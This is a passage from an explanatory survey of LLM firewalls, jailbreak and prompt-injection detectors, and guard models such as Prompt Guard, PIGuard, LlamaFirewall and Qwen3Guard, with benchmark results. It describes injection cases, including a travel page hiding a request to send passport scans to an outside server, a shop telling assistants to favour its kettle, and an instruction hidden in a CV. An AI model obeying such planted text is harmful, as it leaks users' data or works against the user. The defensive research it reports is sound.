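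An application sends text to a cloud service and gets back a verdict. Azure Prompt Shields takes documents separately from the user's prompt and looks for attacks in both. Amazon's service can run automatically when an application uses a model on Amazon's platform, or it can check any text a developer sends it. Google's service has separate checks for prompts and responses. None of these services can check a document that isn't sent to them.

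A library, of which LLM Guard is a typical example, is code that runs inside the application. According to VIPS's *LLM Guard*, a developer passes the model's inputs and outputs through the library's scanners, which return a score, a risk flag and a cleaned copy of the text. The application can send the cleaned copy to the model instead of refusing the request. This flexibility takes more work because each team has to put the checks in the right places and keep them up to date.

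The firewall's position matters most for tool calls, because an action such as a refund is harder to undo than offensive text. Even a gateway that handles all of a model's traffic may not check them. LangWatch's gateway skips its response check when the model returns a tool call, because there is no ordinary text to evaluate. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that uses both positions, with a proxy that scans prompts and answers and a hook in the agent's own software that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The system also writes restrictions into the agent's instructions. Its designers estimate that these restrictions work in about 95% of cases, which they consider too low to rely on alone for payments or deleting data.

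Checking a tool call also requires a detector that can interpret it. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai article, points out that most guard models are trained on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on the steps in between.

ControlNET looks further inside the language model than any of these tools, reading its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CONTROLNET*, designed it for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents and give users different access rights. In their example, a hospital doctor asks for the hospital's revenue. The question contains nothing harmful for a classifier to flag, and a finance officer would be allowed to ask it. ControlNET looks for activations that differ from those expected for the user's role, then steers the model away from the forbidden answer.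 It achieved an AUROC above 0.909 in tests with three open models. Operators who rent a closed model cannot use this method, because the provider does not share the activations.

### LlamaFirewall

Meta's LlamaFirewall is a free library built mainly for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes its three main components. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injection. AlignmentCheck is a language model that reads an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has stopped pursuing the user's goal. CodeShield examines code that the agent writes. Developers can add their own scanners by writing a text pattern or a prompt for a language model.

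Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an agent planning a holiday. A travel site's reply contains a hidden request to send the customer's passport scans to an outside server. If PromptGuard misses the request, AlignmentCheck can still catch it, because sending the scans does not help to plan a holiday. This only works if the agent's written reasoning shows the change of plan. Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck experimental.

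LlamaFirewall can return "allow", "block" or "ask a person". *FinHarness* (2026) tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on a financial agent. When the researchers treated "ask a person" as advice and let the agent continue, 43 of 107 attacks succeeded. When they reanalysed the same records and counted every such verdict as a block, only 6 attacks would have succeeded, but the firewall would also have stopped about half of 54 harmless cases. A bank with enough reviewers could perhaps do much better than either figure suggests, since reviewers would approve many of the harmless cases. The researchers had no reviewers, so they could not measure this.

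*AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov et al., 2026) groups LlamaFirewall with Amazon's service as tools that filter text and cannot control what an agent does. This somewhat understates what LlamaFirewall does, because its AlignmentCheck component follows an agent's reasoning over several steps. But LlamaFirewall has no list of which tools an agent may use, with which inputs and in what order.

### Checks that do not judge harm

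Several useful checks don't need a model that can recognise harmful content. The simplest is a regular expression, a pattern that text either matches or does not. Cloudflare's *PII detection* (PII stands for "personally identifiable information") shows how to find employee numbers that consist of "EMP-" and six digits. The same method finds passwords and secret keys in a fixed format, such as the keys that programs use to identify themselves to a payment service. These checks are fast and their results are easy to explain. But they are also very literal, so Cloudflare's pattern, which is meant to find exactly six digits, would also match the beginning of a longer number.

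Patterns miss personal data that people mention in ordinary sentences. A customer who writes that she paid with her Chase card ending in 1111 has revealed her bank and part of her card number, but the text contains nothing that looks like a complete card number. For such cases Cloudflare uses named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels names, places, numbers and other details in a text. It covers 13 types of data, including dates, locations and people's names. Cloudflare warns against blocking every prompt that contains any of these, because names and dates are common in normal conversation. The shop in the earlier example would block card numbers and ignore the other types.

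Companies may also want to protect text that has no special format, such as an unpublished report. OneShield compares prompts and answers with the company's own documents. Comparing every phrase with every document would take too long, so OneShield first uses embeddings to find the most similar passages, then checks the wording against only those passages. This can catch a copied paragraph even if someone has changed a few words, but the company has to supply the documents in advance.

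Topic limits keep a chatbot on the subjects it is meant to cover. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails stores example requests as embeddings and finds the ones closest to a new prompt, so it depends heavily on good examples. Cloudflare's customers instead describe up to 20 topics in a few words each, and a classifier that needs no further training scores every prompt against the descriptions. The wording of a description makes a large difference. "Financial advice" also matches a remark that the finance team has finished its quarterly report, while "seeking financial advice" does not. If an operator lists four car makers in one description, the classifier looks only for the first.

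A firewall can limit how many requests a visitor sends per minute, regardless of what the text means. This rate limit makes it slower and more expensive to try thousands of variations of an attack. Cloudflare's *Token counting* estimates each prompt's length, so an operator can refuse anything above, say, 4,000 tokens. This protects the operator's budget as well as the model, because providers usually charge by the token.

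CodeShield, the code scanner in LlamaFirewall, uses static analysis, meaning it examines a program without running it. It looks for known kinds of mistake, such as inserting a visitor's text directly into a database command. An ordinary harm classifier would probably miss these mistakes, since insecure code contains no offensive language and the user may have asked for it in good faith. But static analysis can find only mistakes that its rules describe, and a program that passes every rule can still do the wrong thing.

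### Where the comparison with a network firewall fails

A traditional network firewall checks where traffic comes from and where it is going. A web application firewall also checks the content of requests for known forms of attack. Both work well partly because ordinary software accepts a limited set of operations. Molteni gives the example of a bank's website, where a customer can check a balance or make a transfer. The bank can list these operations and refuse everything else, but nobody can list every acceptable sentence a customer might type into a chatbot.

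A deeper difference is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) treats this as an old problem, since many attacks on ordinary software also trick a computer into running data as commands. The best-known is SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the resemblance in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* but argues that it misleads people about the solution.

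Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from everything it is given, so if a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, the model may follow it as readily as the recruiter's. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely solved, and warns against products that claim to "stop" it.

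The other common contrast, that an LLM firewall's verdicts are probabilities while a traditional firewall's are certain, is exaggerated. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues write that web firewalls only allow or block, but Cloudflare's also scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot, and it can log a request or ask for proof that the visitor is human. The consequences of a missed attack matter more. Parameterised queries in the application will still defeat an SQL injection that gets past a web firewall, whereas if an LLM firewall misses a prompt injection, the model behind it may well follow the injected instructions.

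The remaining protection has to come from limits on what the model can do. David C recommends giving a model that reads a stranger's text only that stranger's privileges. An assistant then could not forward files while summarising incoming email, so a hidden instruction to forward them would fail even if the model tried to follow it. Such limits are deterministic and do not depend on recognising the attack.

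Writing these limits by hand for every tool is laborious. Abaev and colleagues try to learn them by recording an agent during a trial period, then permitting only the kinds of input and the sequences of tool calls that occurred. An agent that had only emailed colleagues during the trial could not later email an outside address, and one that had never exported data before sending an email could not start doing so. The result resembles the bank's list of permitted operations, but for actions instead of sentences. The method assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial, and it also blocks legitimate requests that need a new sequence of steps.

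## Detectors for jailbreaks and prompt injection

Limiting an agent's actions reduces the damage from an attack but doesn't identify it. To identify attacks, LLM firewalls usually use a specialised detector that can process a short text in under a tenth of a second. Some of these detectors now raise very few false alarms. Which attacks they catch depends heavily on how closely the text resembles their training data.

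### Three separate questions

Products often use a single label such as "unsafe prompt" for three different questions:

- Is the request harmful?
- Does the text try to make the model ignore its rules or safety training, as a jailbreak does?
- Does text from an untrusted source contain instructions for the model?

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to compare kettles, and the assistant opens a shop's web page where the shop has written that AI models should recommend its kettle above all others. Following this instruction would be harmless and break no rule, so it is not a jailbreak. It is a prompt injection, because the shop is instructing an assistant that should be working for the shopper. If the shop's owner typed the same sentence into a chatbot while writing an advertisement, it would be harmless and neither a jailbreak nor an injection. A detector therefore can't always recognise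 an injection from the words alone and may need to know where they came from.

A request can also be harmful without being an attack on the model. Someone who plainly asks how to make a weapon is using neither a jailbreak nor an injection.

### From text to score

Meta's Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, is a typical early detector. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a filter with 86 million parameters, based on mDeBERTa, a multilingual model from Microsoft. It processes a text in four steps:

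1. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens.
2. The encoder, a neural network that reads text but does not write any, represents each token as a list of numbers and adjusts the list to reflect the surrounding tokens. The word "ignore" gets different numbers in a question about a car's warning light than in an order to a chatbot.
3. A final layer turns the result into one raw score for each label, such as "benign" or "attack".
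4. The software converts the raw scores into probabilities and flags the text if the probability of an attack is above the threshold.

When there are two labels, the detector converts raw scores into probabilities with the same formula as the image detector Q16. Raw scores of 2 for "attack" and 0 for "benign" give an attack probability of 0.88, so the detector flags the text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

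The detector has 86 million parameters, not counting another 192 million that store the starting numbers for each token, according to Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024). It is still small enough to run without a graphics card. Meta trained it on ordinary web text, harmless prompts, known jailbreaks and injections, artificial examples, and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions.

Prompt Guard had three labels: benign, jailbreak and injection. Meta advised developers to check users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users are supposed to give a chatbot instructions. For web pages and other outside text, it recommended checking for both kinds of attack.

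### Long documents

Prompt Guard and its successor can process only 512 tokens at once, which is a few hundred words. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. A 10,000-token report needs 20 segments, so scanning it takes about 20 times as much computation as scanning a short message.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of segments grows. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one segment in 18% of harmless 20-segment reports. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. Splitting a document also removes context. A security manual's introduction may explain that a later chapter quotes real attacks, but a detector that processes the chapter separately won't have that explanation. Some detectors cut off a long text at their limit, which avoids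 the extra computation but leaves the rest of the document unchecked.

### Prompt Guard 1 and 2

In Meta's first tests, Prompt Guard caught 99.9% of jailbreaks in data from the same collections as its training data, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. On a separate collection, it caught 97.5% with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. For injections hidden in other text, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta study of security risks, reports a detection rate of 71.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

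*PromptShield* (2025), an outside test, reported much less favourable results. Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold while wrongly flagging 2.9% of harmless texts. At a stricter threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless texts, it caught 12.8% of attacks. The test counted only the "injection" label, so it may have missed attacks that Prompt Guard had labelled as jailbreaks.

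Meta itself later published a similarly low figure. In a private test described in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, even though its AUC was 0.987. The AUC was high because Prompt Guard scored most attacks above most harmless prompts. But a few harmless prompts scored so high that a threshold set above them also missed most of the attacks.

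Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% in the same test. A smaller version with 22 million parameters caught 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds, compared with 92 for the larger one. Meta attributes the improvement to a change in training, which now penalises the detector for extreme scores on harmless prompts as well as for wrong answers.

Prompt Guard 2 also has a narrower task. Meta dropped the "injection" label because it was too broad to be useful. The detector now flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. It probably wouldn't flag the sentence about the kettle, which doesn't try to override any instructions.

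### False alarms from trigger words

Attacks tend to repeat certain words, and a detector can learn to react to those words instead of the meaning of the text. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI v2, a popular free detector, classified the question as an injection, apparently because it gave far too much weight to the word "ignore".

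To measure this problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts. They first ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts. For each word *w*, they calculated

Δ*r*(*w*) = rank among ordinary prompts − rank among attacks

where the most frequent word has rank 1. A word that ranks 3,000th in ordinary prompts but 50th in attacks has a difference of 2,950, which makes it a likely trigger word. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, with 113 sentences for each of three levels (one, two or three trigger words), and the researchers checked the results by hand.

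Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard. They later renamed it PIGuard over a licensing issue, according to leolee99's *PIGuard*, the model's download page. They trained a first version on about 77,000 examples, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

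| Tool | NotInject prompts passed | Other harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |
| Lakera Guard (commercial service) | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
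| GPT-4o (general-purpose judge) | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |

Prompt Guard 1 let through only three of the 339 NotInject prompts. It also wrongly flagged 73% of the other harmless prompts, far more than in Meta's tests. If Li and Liu counted its "injection" label as a flag, that could explain much of the difference. Meta intended the label for text from outside sources, and users' prompts could trigger it because most contain instructions.

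Li and Liu describe ProtectAI's 56.6% as close to random guessing. That comparison is misleading because every NotInject prompt is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 comes close to 100% but catches few attacks. PIGuard's result is more impressive because PIGuard also catches most attacks, nearly matching GPT-4o in a tiny fraction of the time. The advertised improvement of 30.8% over the best open detector is relative. Averaged over the three measures, PIGuard's accuracy was 83.5% and ProtectAI's was 63.8%, a difference of about 20 percentage points. The conference version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the improvement as 30.4%.

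The additional sentences helped. Without them, the same detector let through 64.3% of the NotInject prompts and caught 76.0% of the attacks. With another method of reducing bias, it let through 86.7% of the prompts but caught only 65.5% of the attacks. PIGuard's method improved both rates. Training from scratch was important, because fine-tuning the existing detector on the new sentences raised its NotInject score only to 68.1%.

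### How far the improvement extends

NotInject is a fairly easy test for PIGuard because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test prompts and PIGuard's additional training sentences by building harmless sentences around suspicious words. The test prompts themselves were not in the training data. In Mozilla.ai's tests, PIGuard wrongly flagged 8.4% of NotInject prompts (*PIGuard*), compared with 3.2% for Prompt Guard 2 (*Prompt Guard 2*). Mozilla.ai notes that PIGuard's training data may have contaminated its result. The percentages match 8 and 3 out of 95 prompts, so Mozilla.ai probably used only part of NotInject, and the difference could be due to chance.

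More trigger words cause more false alarms even in some larger guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a guard called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Other guards had smaller increases, and two flagged none of the prompts.

Harmless text from real sources is a harder test. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts on security and related topics from public datasets and wrote another 600. One detector they trained had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged about a third of the public prompts. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. False alarms could still be a serious problem for a company whose staff ask about security all day.

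Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim trained each of three types of detector five times and tried thresholds from 0 to 1. No combination of detector and threshold had both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. For one type, the best threshold on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five training runs, which differed only in their random starting point. A threshold that works for one copy of a detector may therefore not work for another.

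They also tried adding harmless examples that resembled attacks, much as Li and Liu had done. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written but left many on the public ones. PIGuard's improvement on artificial sentences may likewise not carry over fully to real text.

A detector can also mistake a text's format for evidence of an attack. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), adding 24 training examples raised the detection rate for attacks in unfamiliar formats from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the share of harmless prompts in those formats that the detector let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%, apparently because it had learned to flag the formats themselves.

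### Text from an agent's tools

An agent's detector reads users' prompts as well as data such as calendar entries and bank records. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on such data. The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an assistant for tasks such as banking and travel, τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

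The first column of figures below shows false alarms at each detector's default threshold. The other columns show detection at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in that test. Liu set this threshold on the test data, which favours the detectors.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo texts flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
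| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change. Because most tasks involve several such texts, its false alarms would have interrupted 60% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 2% for Prompt Guard 2. These false alarms are partly due to how software formats the data. In a related test, removing the field names and leaving only their values cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%.

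PIGuard had the best result on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data contained 1,116 BIPIA texts. Liu excluded the attacks in that data, but the remaining attacks had the same form and appeared in the same kinds of document. Li and Liu also used BIPIA attacks in their own evaluation, so PIGuard's 77.4% detection rate in that evaluation probably overstates how well it handles unfamiliar text.

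PIGuard's training data included most of the τ-bench attacks, but as short prompts instead of inside a tool's output. This did not improve detection, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts with familiar attacks and 55.8% of those with new ones. Horizon-Labs, a free detector from 2026, did best on both agent tests. It was trained on documents and tool outputs with instructions planted in them, but not on data from any of the three benchmarks.

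Prompt Guard 2 did much better than the first version in the agent tests but worse on BIPIA. Its narrower task may be the reason. AgentDojo's attacks are mostly explicit commands to the model, while many of BIPIA's read like ordinary requests, as the sentence about the kettle does. Almost every detector missed most of the BIPIA instructions to carry out a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other tool caught more than 20%.

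Showing the detector the user's request might help, since an injection is an instruction the user did not ask for. Liu gave two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the request along with each tool output. The models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the agent tests, about as many as Prompt Guard 2 but fewer than Horizon-Labs. Liu tried only one wording of the instructions, so a better one might improve the result.

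Other studies also find that detectors do worse on unfamiliar data. On a public set of human-written injections, *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports that its own detector and ProtectAI's each caught fewer than half, while a detector trained on another part of the same set caught 98.3%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) estimates that the usual practice of drawing training and test examples from the same datasets overstates performance on new datasets by 8 to 16 percentage points. Attackers who adapt to a known detector lower its detection rate further.

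### Classifying text embeddings

Like the image detectors based on CLIP, a text detector can put a small classifier on top of ready-made embeddings. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing 33-million-parameter model to turn each prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers. The paper tests seven classifiers on these embeddings. The simplest, logistic regression, converts a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability. Reflex-Guard blocks the prompt if the probability is at least 0.25.

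The researchers trained the classifiers on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. The best one caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts in the test. It took an average of 70 milliseconds in one full measurement and 53 in another, which is fast for an inexpensive graphics card. The paper's summary pairs the 95.9% figure with a time of 37.6 milliseconds, but that time belongs to a different classifier and leaves out some overhead. The comparison with Llama Guard 2, at 255 milliseconds, is less informative because Ahmed and colleagues took that figure from earlier work instead of running both tools on the same hardware.

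Its false-positive rate is unclear. The paper reports 5.4% for logistic regression, but the published precision and detection rate imply about 8%. The best classifier's precision and detection rate imply about 6%. However, the paper also says that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, which would mean there were no false positives.

In tests on three additional sets of disguised harmful prompts, Reflex-Guard caught every attack in two sets but none of the 60 in the third. It caught all 60 after the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03. They report that the lower threshold caused no false alarms, but this claim relies on the same doubtful figures for harmless prompts.

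Most training examples labelled "harmful" are requests for harmful content, so Reflex-Guard mainly detects harm rather than the wording of a jailbreak. Ahmed and colleagues did not test it on instructions hidden in documents.

### Reading a model's own token scores

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model as the detector, without extra training. It asks the model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100 and provides some graded examples as a guide. Much as ShieldGemma 2 uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", SelfGrader converts the model's scores for the number tokens into probabilities and calculates the average grade. If 60 and 80 each have a probability of 0.5, the average is 70. A single written answer would be either 60 or 80, which would hide the model's uncertainty.

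SelfGrader then asks the model to grade how benign the same prompt is. With *m* as the average malicious grade and *b* as the average benign grade, the final score is

score = 0.5 × *m* + 0.5 × (100 − *b*)

and SelfGrader blocks the prompt if the score is above 50. A student's question about how computer viruses spread might get 60 for maliciousness and 80 for benignness. Its final score is 40, so it passes, although the malicious grade alone would have blocked it.

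The benign grade made a large difference in the tests, which used Llama-3-8B:

| Version | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full SelfGrader | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Without the benign grade | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Without the malicious grade | 48.5% | 0.2% |
| Without graded examples | 70.3% | 0.7% |

SelfGrader added 0.77 seconds per prompt, far more than Reflex-Guard. SelfGrader needs little extra memory if the protected model does the grading. If a provider does not share the model's token scores, the operator has to run a separate open model as the grader.

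The paper's speed comparisons may be unreliable. It gives Prompt Guard's time as 10.28 seconds, whereas Meta reports 92 milliseconds and Li and Liu measured 15 milliseconds. Different hardware is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 100 times, so the paper's test setup was probably at fault.

Its results also mix detection of harm with detection of jailbreaks. Prompt Guard caught every prompt in two of the six attack sets but missed every prompt in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Prompt Guard was overfitted to its training data. A simpler explanation is that many of these questions are harmful but don't try to override the model's instructions, which is what Prompt Guard is designed to detect. SelfGrader, which is instructed to assess harm, missed only 12% of them.

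## Guard models that judge the content of prompts and responses

A plain request for help with a burglary would probably get past Prompt Guard 2, because the request does not try to override a model's instructions. To block it, an operator needs a tool that judges its content, such as a guard model.

### How a language model becomes a classifier

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for most later guard models. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they fine-tuned Llama 2, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters. Their dataset had 13,997 prompts, each with a response, and Meta's in-house testers labelled the prompt and the response separately. The guard's input has four parts:

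1. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. The taxonomy, with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each category.
3. The conversation.
4. The output format, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and the codes of any violated categories on the second.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard model should judge the user's message "safe" and the chatbot's answer "unsafe", adding "O3", the code for criminal planning, to the second verdict. The same model does both jobs, and only the wording of the task changes.

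"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the probability of the first token can serve as a score, much as the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" do for ShieldGemma 2. To get a separate score for each category, the operator can run the guard once per category with only that category in the input.

The original taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. The dataset had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm.

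Operators can remove or replace categories without retraining the guard. To make this possible, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from some training examples and relabelled those examples "safe". Helff and colleagues later used a similar method for LlavaGuard. This training teaches a guard to stop enforcing a deleted rule, but not to enforce a new one. For each new category, Inan and colleagues suggest writing a description and adding two to four examples.

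### Later guards and their languages

Llama Guard 2 has eight billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 has text versions with one billion and eight billion parameters, which cover 14 categories and eight languages, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. Most of the categories come from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Hugging Face's list of categories for Llama Guard 4 includes defamation, privacy, elections and specialised advice, none of which had its own category in the first Llama Guard.

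Llama Guard 3 also had a separate version for images. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* notes that the model rescales each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which could make small writing illegible. DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* explains that Llama Guard 4 is a single model that replaces both the image version and the eight-billion-parameter text version, and that it accepts several images in a prompt.

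Other developers have built similar guards. All of those in the table judge both prompts and responses.

| Guard | Parameters | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 1 or 8 billion | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Same as Llama Guard 3 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Several sizes, down to 38 million | English |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | Much stronger in English than in most others |
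| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 17 in its developers' test of responses |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 119, including dialects |

*Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard that answers "Yes" or "No" for one risk at a time. It can check for harmful content, and it can also check whether the documents a chatbot retrieved support its answer. It accepts custom definitions of risk, but its developers warn that these need testing.

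A guard may support many languages but work much better in some than in others. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares several guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts. Nemotron Safety Guard had an F1 of 95.4% in English but 21.1% in Arabic, while PolyGuard's fell only from 91.2% to 84.9%. Qwen3Guard's own training data is also uneven, with Chinese and English making up nearly half of it. The team used machine translation to produce examples in 15 more languages. For most of the 119 languages it supports, the guard must rely largely on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned.

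### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. A question about how burglars choose houses might be acceptable on a home-security website but not on one for children. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

People had labelled few examples as controversial, so the Qwen team used disagreement between models to find more. They split the training data in half and trained two guards on the first half, one inclined to flag doubtful content and one inclined to pass it. They ran both guards on the second half and marked an item as controversial if the verdicts conflicted. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

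The two guards were trained on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The report says that more safe examples make a guard more permissive, but it describes the guard with more safe examples as the strict one. It probably reverses the guards' names in one place.

The table shows F1, as a percentage, for the eight-billion-parameter version on three public sets of prompts.

| Test | Strict mode | Loose mode |
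|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven prompt tests | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The better mode depends on how broadly each test's creators defined harm. Qwen3Guard's reported average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test, chosen after the results were known. With either mode fixed, its average is slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. An operator can still benefit from having two modes if a sample of labelled traffic shows which one fits the policy.

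Loose mode also weakens the guard much more in some languages than in others. On RTP-LX, switching from strict to loose mode lowered F1 from 92.1% to 74.8% in English, and from an average of 83.9% to 43.9% across 30 less common languages. A company that chose loose mode after testing only in English could lose far more protection than it expected.

### Why responses need their own check

The tiger example shows that a harmless question can get a harmful answer. This was fairly common in Llama Guard's dataset, which had 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe responses, so at least 678 unsafe responses followed safe prompts. The true number is probably much higher, because the chatbot refused some of the unsafe prompts.

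When a chatbot refuses a harmful prompt, the response is safe even though the prompt is not. Qwen3Guard therefore also reports whether a response is a refusal, which helps an operator measure how often a chatbot refuses. The prompt may also matter more than the response for hate speech. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of their test of responses because most of their hateful prompts were statements, and the chatbot's replies tended to agree without adding anything new.

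The rules for prompts and responses can also differ. One of Llama Guard's rules applies only to responses. If a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, the response must link to health resources, and even a supportive response without such links counts as a violation. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category for prompts only, since the response to a successful jailbreak falls under another category, such as violence.

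A guard model usually needs the prompt to judge the response. "Yes, that should be enough" is harmless if the user asked about flour for a cake, but not if they asked about poison for a neighbour's dog.

Strict and loose modes give more similar results on responses than on prompts. The Qwen team suggests that this is because some datasets label a doubtful prompt as safe, on the assumption that the chatbot will answer it safely, while others label it as unsafe. Allowing doubtful prompts is less risky when responses are also checked.

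### Judging an answer before it is complete

Most guard models judge a finished response, so they do not suit streamed answers. An operator could run such a guard repeatedly on the unfinished text, for example after every 32 tokens, but it would have to reprocess the answer from the beginning each time unless its software stored the earlier computation. Without that storage, the ten checks on a 320-token answer would process 1,760 tokens in total. A 3,200-token answer would need 100 checks, which would process 161,600 tokens, about 50 times the length of the answer.

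Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that avoids this. It reads each token once, as the chatbot produces it, and a small classifier on top of the language model immediately labels the text safe, controversial or unsafe. To reduce false alarms, it flags a response only after two suspicious tokens in a row.

To train this version, the Qwen team needed to know where each harmful response became harmful. They cut the response off after each token and had several language models complete it. If at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial, that token was a candidate for the start of the harm. But when the question was harmful, even a harmless opening such as "Certainly, the first step is" may nearly always lead to a harmful completion. Another model therefore judged whether the text up to that token was already harmful, without guessing what came next. The team marked the first token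 that met both conditions as the start of the harm.

The team tested the guard on 813 responses in which annotators had marked the first harmful or controversial sentence. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. The team had discarded responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the rate may be lower on ordinary traffic.

Another test used 569 responses that included a reasoning model's written thoughts, which are longer and less orderly. The guard caught the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of these responses. A user could read several sentences of a harmful answer in 128 tokens, though many products hide a model's thoughts from users.

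Judging incomplete text makes the guard slightly less accurate. On English responses, the streaming versions scored two to three points lower in average F1 than the ordinary versions.

### Guards that reason before deciding

Llama Guard gives its verdict in its first token. A guard that writes out its reasoning first, such as GuardReasoner-VL, can take into account the context and the user's likely intent, which should help with ambiguous prompts. It is slower, though, because a language model writes one token at a time.

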